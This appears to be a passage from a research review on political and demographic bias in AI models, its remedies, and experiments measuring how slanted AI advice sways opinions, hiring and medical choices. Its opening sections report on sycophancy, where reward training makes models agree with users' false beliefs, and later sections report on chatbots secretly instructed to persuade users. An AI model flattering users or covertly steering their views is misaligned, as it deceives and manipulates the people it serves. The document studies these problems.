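$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\beta(r_A-r_C)},$$

where $\beta$ is how strongly training pursues the reward.

Suppose raters prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time, and the model initially agrees with the false belief 30% of the time. The difference in scores is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The model's rate of agreement rises to 39% with $\beta = 1$ and to 77% with $\beta = 5$. The second figure is well above the raters' 60%, so a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

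Using raters from both parties wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. The bias is towards the user's view, so the same raters could reward answers that match each user's politics, whether left-wing or right-wing.

To find out how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to many factual questions in which the user was wrong. For each question, 64 answers agreed with the user and 64 corrected them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. Ratings can therefore also make a model more willing to correct people, if correcting answers are rated higher.

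The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the score when an answer endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the advantage of agreement. They prove that the right penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested it in training. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and it doesn't apply directly to values, because a user who wants lower taxes isn't making a factual error.

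### Neutrality instructions

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be neutral. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the instruction that Anthropic adds to Claude on its website. They asked for praise and criticism of 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. An AI judge scored whether the two answers in a pair were similar in tone and framing, and whether each did what the user had asked.

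| Model | Even in tone and framing | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with the instruction | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after balanced training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The instruction made Claude's answers more even-handed but less helpful, by about the same amount. Many answers went from fully to partly helpful. Helpfulness fell partly because the requests asked for one side of an argument, so an unrequested counterargument got in the way. A counterargument may be welcome when someone asks an open question, which could be why the users in Hall and colleagues' study preferred answers written under a neutrality instruction. Neither of Phan's scores measures accuracy, and an instruction to present both sides could create false balance if the model applied it to settled facts.

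An instruction may not stop sycophancy either. Fu and colleagues gave five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona in the system prompt. This changed the models' usual position but did little to reduce their shift towards the user's politics. Personas can also affect accuracy on other tasks. In Debevc and colleagues' tests, models classified the sentiment of texts most accurately with a centrist persona or none.

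### Training on balanced examples

Phan's team also trained Qwen3-14B, a small public model, on about 1,000 prompts. One half rewarded direct, useful answers, and the other half rewarded answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, but only if they were also helpful. Without both rewards, the model could have looked balanced by hedging everything, or helpful by adopting whatever slant the user asked for.

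The trained model beat every commercial model in the comparison on both scores. The training used Gemini as the judge and the test used GPT-5.5, so the improvement wasn't limited to the judge used in training. The model also improved on Anthropic's test of paired requests, which uses different prompts. Its share of even-handed pairs rose from 82% to 98%, and its refusals fell from 4% to zero. The share of answers that offered opposing views unprompted rose slightly, from 39% to 43%.

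The model still leaned left when it had to choose between American policies, though less than before. The model was also small, and the prompts were single requests, mainly about American politics. The improvement may not last through a long conversation in which the user gradually reveals a political view.

Another weak point is defining balance as the midpoint between left-leaning and right-leaning examples. An AI wrote the examples, and if one set was more extreme, the midpoint would be slanted. On a factual question, the midpoint could be false. Phan and colleagues say the method is meant to leave consensus positions unchanged, but their scores for tone and helpfulness can't show whether it does.

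### Editing a model's internal representations

A model represents traits such as gender partly as directions in the numbers it computes while reading. Anyone with access to those numbers can remove the differences along one direction, so that the model treats men and women more alike. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender in public models that screened CVs. Gaps in interview rates had reached 12% despite written warnings against bias. The edit reduced them to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%, with little loss of general ability. They found the directions using simple artificial examples, but the edit still worked under realistic hiring conditions.

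An employer who uses a commercial model through an API can't make this edit, because only the provider has access to the model's internals. Political bias may also be harder to remove. A hiring tool doesn't need to know a candidate's gender, but a model can't explain a debate about abortion without representing the opposing views. Debevc and colleagues say that earlier attempts to steer models' politics, through further training or internal edits, had mixed results.

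### Hiding names and limiting memory

Employers and journals can remove names before giving a document to a model, but other details may reveal the same information, as they did in the experiments on hiring and peer review. Removing more details can make the output less accurate. For example, a medical model that isn't given a patient's sex may miss a diagnosis.

Switching off a chatbot's memory removes one source of information about the user's politics, but the user can still reveal a view in the question. It probably has only a small effect on the average answer, as in the Princeton audit of ChatGPT. Fu and colleagues found that the combined effect of a user's profile and stated opinion was usually smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a profile alone moves an answer by 4 points, an opinion alone by 3, and both together by 5. If the user still states the opinion, hiding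 the profile from the chatbot would reduce the shift by only 2 points. Switching off memory also removes useful personalisation, such as advice that draws on an earlier conversation about the user's job.

### When remedies conflict

A remedy that brings answers closer to one reference point can move them away from another. One of the 50 pairs in Phan and colleagues' test matches "systemic racism" with "rugged individualism", and one prompt asks for evidence that each is good. Under the standard of equal treatment, the model should make both cases equally readily and in a similar tone.

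Systemic racism is a form of discrimination, so it isn't comparable to rugged individualism, an ideal of self-reliance that many people admire and others criticise. An accurate model would say more in favour of rugged individualism, and could score lower on equal treatment as a result. Training the model until the two answers matched would raise that score, but it would have to overstate the case for racism or understate the case for self-reliance. Pairs such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan carry less of this risk, so a developer who trains for balance has to check that the subjects are comparable before treating a difference between the answers as bias.

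## Whether biased output changes what people think and decide

A biased output harms someone only if it has consequences. The summary of Mrs Smith's notes reduces her care only if a social worker reads it, believes it and then approves less help than the full notes would have justified. A social worker who opens the notes might catch the omission. But if software rejects a job applicant and nobody reviews the result, the biased output determines the outcome.

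A change of mind isn't necessarily a harm either. A chatbot that talks someone out of a false belief has influenced them for the better. Researchers therefore have to find out whether an output changes opinions or decisions before anyone can judge whether the change is bad. They use randomised experiments:

1. Ask participants for an opinion, or give them a decision to make.
2. Assign them at random to a slanted AI, a neutral AI or no AI.
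3. Let them use it, then measure their opinions or decisions again.
4. Compare the groups' averages.

Because chance decides who gets which AI, the groups should be alike in other ways. The usual measure of the effect is

$$d = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{slanted}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{neutral}}}{s},$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average answer and $s$ is the standard deviation, the typical spread of answers among people. If $d$ is 0.2, the average person in the slanted group is further along the scale than about 58% of the neutral group. Comparing the slanted group with people who had no AI answers a different question, because it also picks up the effect of any accurate information the AI provides.

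### Deliberately slanted chatbots

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made it liberal, conservative or neither. In one task, participants asked it about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In the other, they played a mayor. They divided a budget among four services, got the chatbot's feedback and then made a final decision.

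People moved towards the chatbot's side even when it opposed their own party. These are the average changes in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points:

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Four of the eight changes differed significantly from those with the neutral chatbot: both parties' changes on education, the Democrats' on veterans and the Republicans' on public safety.

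The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one. They differed mainly in emphasis, with the conservative chatbot talking more about security and the liberal one more about fairness.

About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, and they were swayed about as much as those who didn't. This is weak evidence that noticing the slant doesn't protect people from it, because the sample was small and those who noticed may have differed from the rest in other ways.

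The neutral chatbot had an effect too, moving participants from both parties in a liberal direction on topics that liberals tend to support. GPT-3.5 may have had a liberal bias of its own, or people may have liked what they learned about an unfamiliar policy. Fisher's experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't separate these explanations.

Chatbots can also shift people's views on presidential candidates, which are usually firmer than their views on covenant marriage. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes experiments by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025. In the American experiments, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and some Trump supporters came to see Kamala Harris more favourably. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia,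 2025), so the effect in a real campaign could be different. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Warning people that a chatbot is biased can weaken its influence on them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It persuaded them less when they had first been told it was politically biased. This is better evidence about the effect of awareness than Fisher's, because the researchers randomly assigned the warning. But ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among academic economists, so the warning also made people less willing to accept good information.

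Simply labeling text as AI-generated seems to have less effect. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports an experiment on over 1,500 Americans in which such labels didn't make policy messages less persuasive, although most participants believed the labels.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most of these experiments, people talked about politics because a researcher had asked them to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in three American states. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups.

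For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that was secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this whenever the subject came up naturally, for example in a chat about jobs. The other two groups used the normal chatbot. At the end, people in one of these groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

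| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion ($d$) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Equivalent change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect is so small that the evidence barely distinguishes it from zero. One reason is that participants seldom saw the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers tried to increase exposure. Only a third of the group had seen a mention five weeks into the treatment, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page.

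Rarity explains only part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, its average effect on them was

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07,$$

which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The passages that named basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition didn't seem to help. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

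The effect may also fade quickly. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, $d$ was about 0.10. Velez and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, and those people chose their own topics, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Users whose chatbot had the covert instruction rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as the other users during the study, but the researchers were paying everyone to have at least ten conversations a week.

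### What this implies for unintended slant

A lean that a model picks up in training is usually weaker than the slant in these experiments, because nobody has told the model to change anyone's mind. The average shift linked to memory in real ChatGPT accounts was only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. If a deliberate covert campaign moved opinion by about 1 point, an accidental lean should usually change any one person's opinion by less.

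The comparison isn't exact, because an accidental lean can affect the answer whenever a user asks about politics, not only when the conversation offers an opening. In a side test closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced or a rosier view of it. The rosier version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A much milder instruction therefore had about half the effect of the open argument about basic income, though the topics and questions differed.

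The effect of biased output depends heavily on how often people ask about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A bias for or against one candidate would therefore reach few conversations, while a general bias on policy could reach more than ten times as many.

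The effect of bias on a vote also depends on whether it pushes people in the same direction. The covert chatbot argued against each user's own view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions. A model with a left-wing lean would push most of its users the same way. Suppose a fifth of voters use such a model and it moves 1 in 100 of them from one candidate to the other. The first candidate would lose 0.2 points of the total vote and the second would gain 0.2, changing the margin by 0.4 points. Only a few elections are that close. The assumed shift of 1 in 100 may also be too high, since Velez's team chose basic income because opinions on it should be easy to move, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

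A chatbot that leans towards each user's own party may have even less effect. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations meant to weaken people's views reduced their confidence for up to 21 days, but conversations meant to strengthen their views had no detectable effect. Fisher's results are only partly consistent with this, because Democrats who used a liberal chatbot became less favourable to conservative topics than Democrats who used a neutral one. Their views may have been easier to change because they knew little about the topics beforehand.

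### Biased advice about job applicants

Someone screening CVs with AI sees its opinion beside each application. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how much that opinion affects the choice of candidates in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited 528 Americans online, most with little or no hiring experience. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all similarly qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, so anyone paying attention had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

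The recommendations came from the researchers rather than a working AI. They based the moderate level of bias on the preferences of three real language models. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | How often participants chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
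| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only a little when it was severe. Even among those who called its recommendations poor, severe bias against White candidates lowered the chance that they chose mostly White candidates for these jobs by about 45 percentage points.

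Wilson's team also had some participants first take an implicit association test as a form of training. The test measures how quickly people link groups with ideas, in this case race with social status, and many employers use similar ones. Taking it seemed to shift choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the benefit is uncertain.

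The design probably exaggerates how much people follow an AI. The candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow a recommendation without making a worse choice, and they had no stake in the outcome. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that addressed both problems. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of real people for a job or a loan. The professionals' pay depended on how well the person they chose had done in a test of arithmetic or trustworthiness.

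Their AI was a conventional prediction program, not a language model. One version ignored gender and nationality, and the other favoured men and Germans. The researchers told users of the second version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals followed neither version closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

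This was still enough to change whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair version, that preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory version they favoured men. They followed the discriminatory version as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. No group used the discriminatory version without a warning, though, so the warning may still have reduced their reliance on it somewhat.

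These results are a problem for rules, such as the US policy on federal hiring, that relax safeguards when a person reviews the AI's output. But people can do better when they do more of the work themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform produced lists of candidates that were fairer by gender than lists from AI matching alone, and that more deliberation was associated with fairer lists. The study compared existing ways of recruiting rather than assigning them at random, so other differences between the searches could explain part of the result.

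### Wrong advice to doctors

Medical experiments have mostly tested wrong advice, rather than advice biased against a group of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

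A doctor could use explanations to check the AI's reasoning, but they don't reliably reduce this deference and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026).

When doctors defer to biased AI advice, their care can become biased too. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice on 5% of wealthy patients and 10% of poor ones, and doctors accept half of the wrong advice in each group. They then make wrong decisions for 2.5% of wealthy patients and 5% of poor ones. The doctors have prevented half the errors in both groups, but poor patients are still twice as likely to suffer one.

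Doctors might reject more of the wrong advice for one group of patients than for another. A trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* (2026), used a design that could detect this. Fifty physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, who was either a White man or a Black woman. They made their decisions and could then revise them after advice from a tool based on GPT-4. Repeating the trial with deliberately biased advice would test whether doctors correct the bias or pass it on.

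### Conversations about climate action

The closest environmental experiment tested a chatbot designed to help. In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,201 Americans who were already alarmed about climate change, a group that often misjudges which of their own actions matter most. One group talked to a chatbot that had data on the effects of different actions and some facts about the user, so it wouldn't recommend a heat pump to a renter. A second group used the same model without these additions, a third searched the web and a fourth did nothing.

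Everyone then ranked 14 actions by how much they reduce emissions, and said how likely they were to take them:

| Group | Average ranking error, in places | Intention to take high-impact actions, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised climate chatbot | 4.01 | 3.56 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 4.23 | 3.43 |
| Web search | 4.18 | 3.36 |
| No intervention | 4.26 | 3.40 |

The personalised chatbot improved people's rankings compared with the ordinary chatbot or nothing, but not significantly compared with a web search. It clearly improved intentions only when compared with the web search. The gains were small, at about a quarter of a place in the rankings and 0.2 points or less on the intention scale. Support for climate policies didn't change, though it was already about 85 out of 100.

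Remshard and colleagues suggest that chatbots in general may motivate people, because the personalised chatbot didn't significantly outperform the ordinary one on intentions. The averages give this little support, since the ordinary chatbot's score was much closer to that of the group that did nothing than to the personalised chatbot's.

A chatbot's recommendations can therefore change people's plans a little. A chatbot that kept recommending weak measures, as those in van der Ven's study did with public awareness, might lead people to make less useful plans, but this experiment didn't test that. It also measured intentions straight after the conversation, and many people who intend to eat less meat or drive less never do. The effects of similar conversations have often faded. Remshard and colleagues cite two studies of people sceptical about climate change. In one, about 36% of the effect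 remained after a month, and in the other it had gone within two weeks.

### Real decisions and shared slants

Hardly any of these experiments measured effects on real votes, hires or treatments. The 21-point shift on basic income was in survey answers, and the participants who chose job candidates did not actually hire anyone. The experiment in which laypeople read general scientific claims too broadly measured how they interpreted the claims, not what they did afterward.

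Researchers can also study real outcomes, though this is harder. In two hiring experiments, *Better Together* (2025) found that finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from CVs. A similar experiment could compare pass rates and job offers across different groups. In medicine, *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of older software that reads heart traces. Clinicians accepted its wrong diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. Votes are harder to study because ballots are secret, so researchers have to rely on what people say they did.

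Long-term effects are also uncertain. Eight weeks is long for an experiment of this kind, but people may use the same chatbot for years. Small effects could build up over that time, or the effect of each conversation could wear off before the next. The weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues showed no clear sign of a build-up.

The experiments also test people one at a time, although millions may receive the same slant. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. If all ten follow the same model and it gives each the same answer, the chance is 20%. An experiment that tests employers individually would miss this difference, even if it measured each one's bias perfectly.

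Political opinions can also spread from people who use a chatbot to people who don't. To measure this, researchers could assign whole towns to different versions of a chatbot and survey residents, including those who had never used it. They would need many towns and a company willing to take part. Giving some towns a slanted version before an election would also be hard to justify, so a more acceptable test might compare a company's usual model with one trained to be more balanced.
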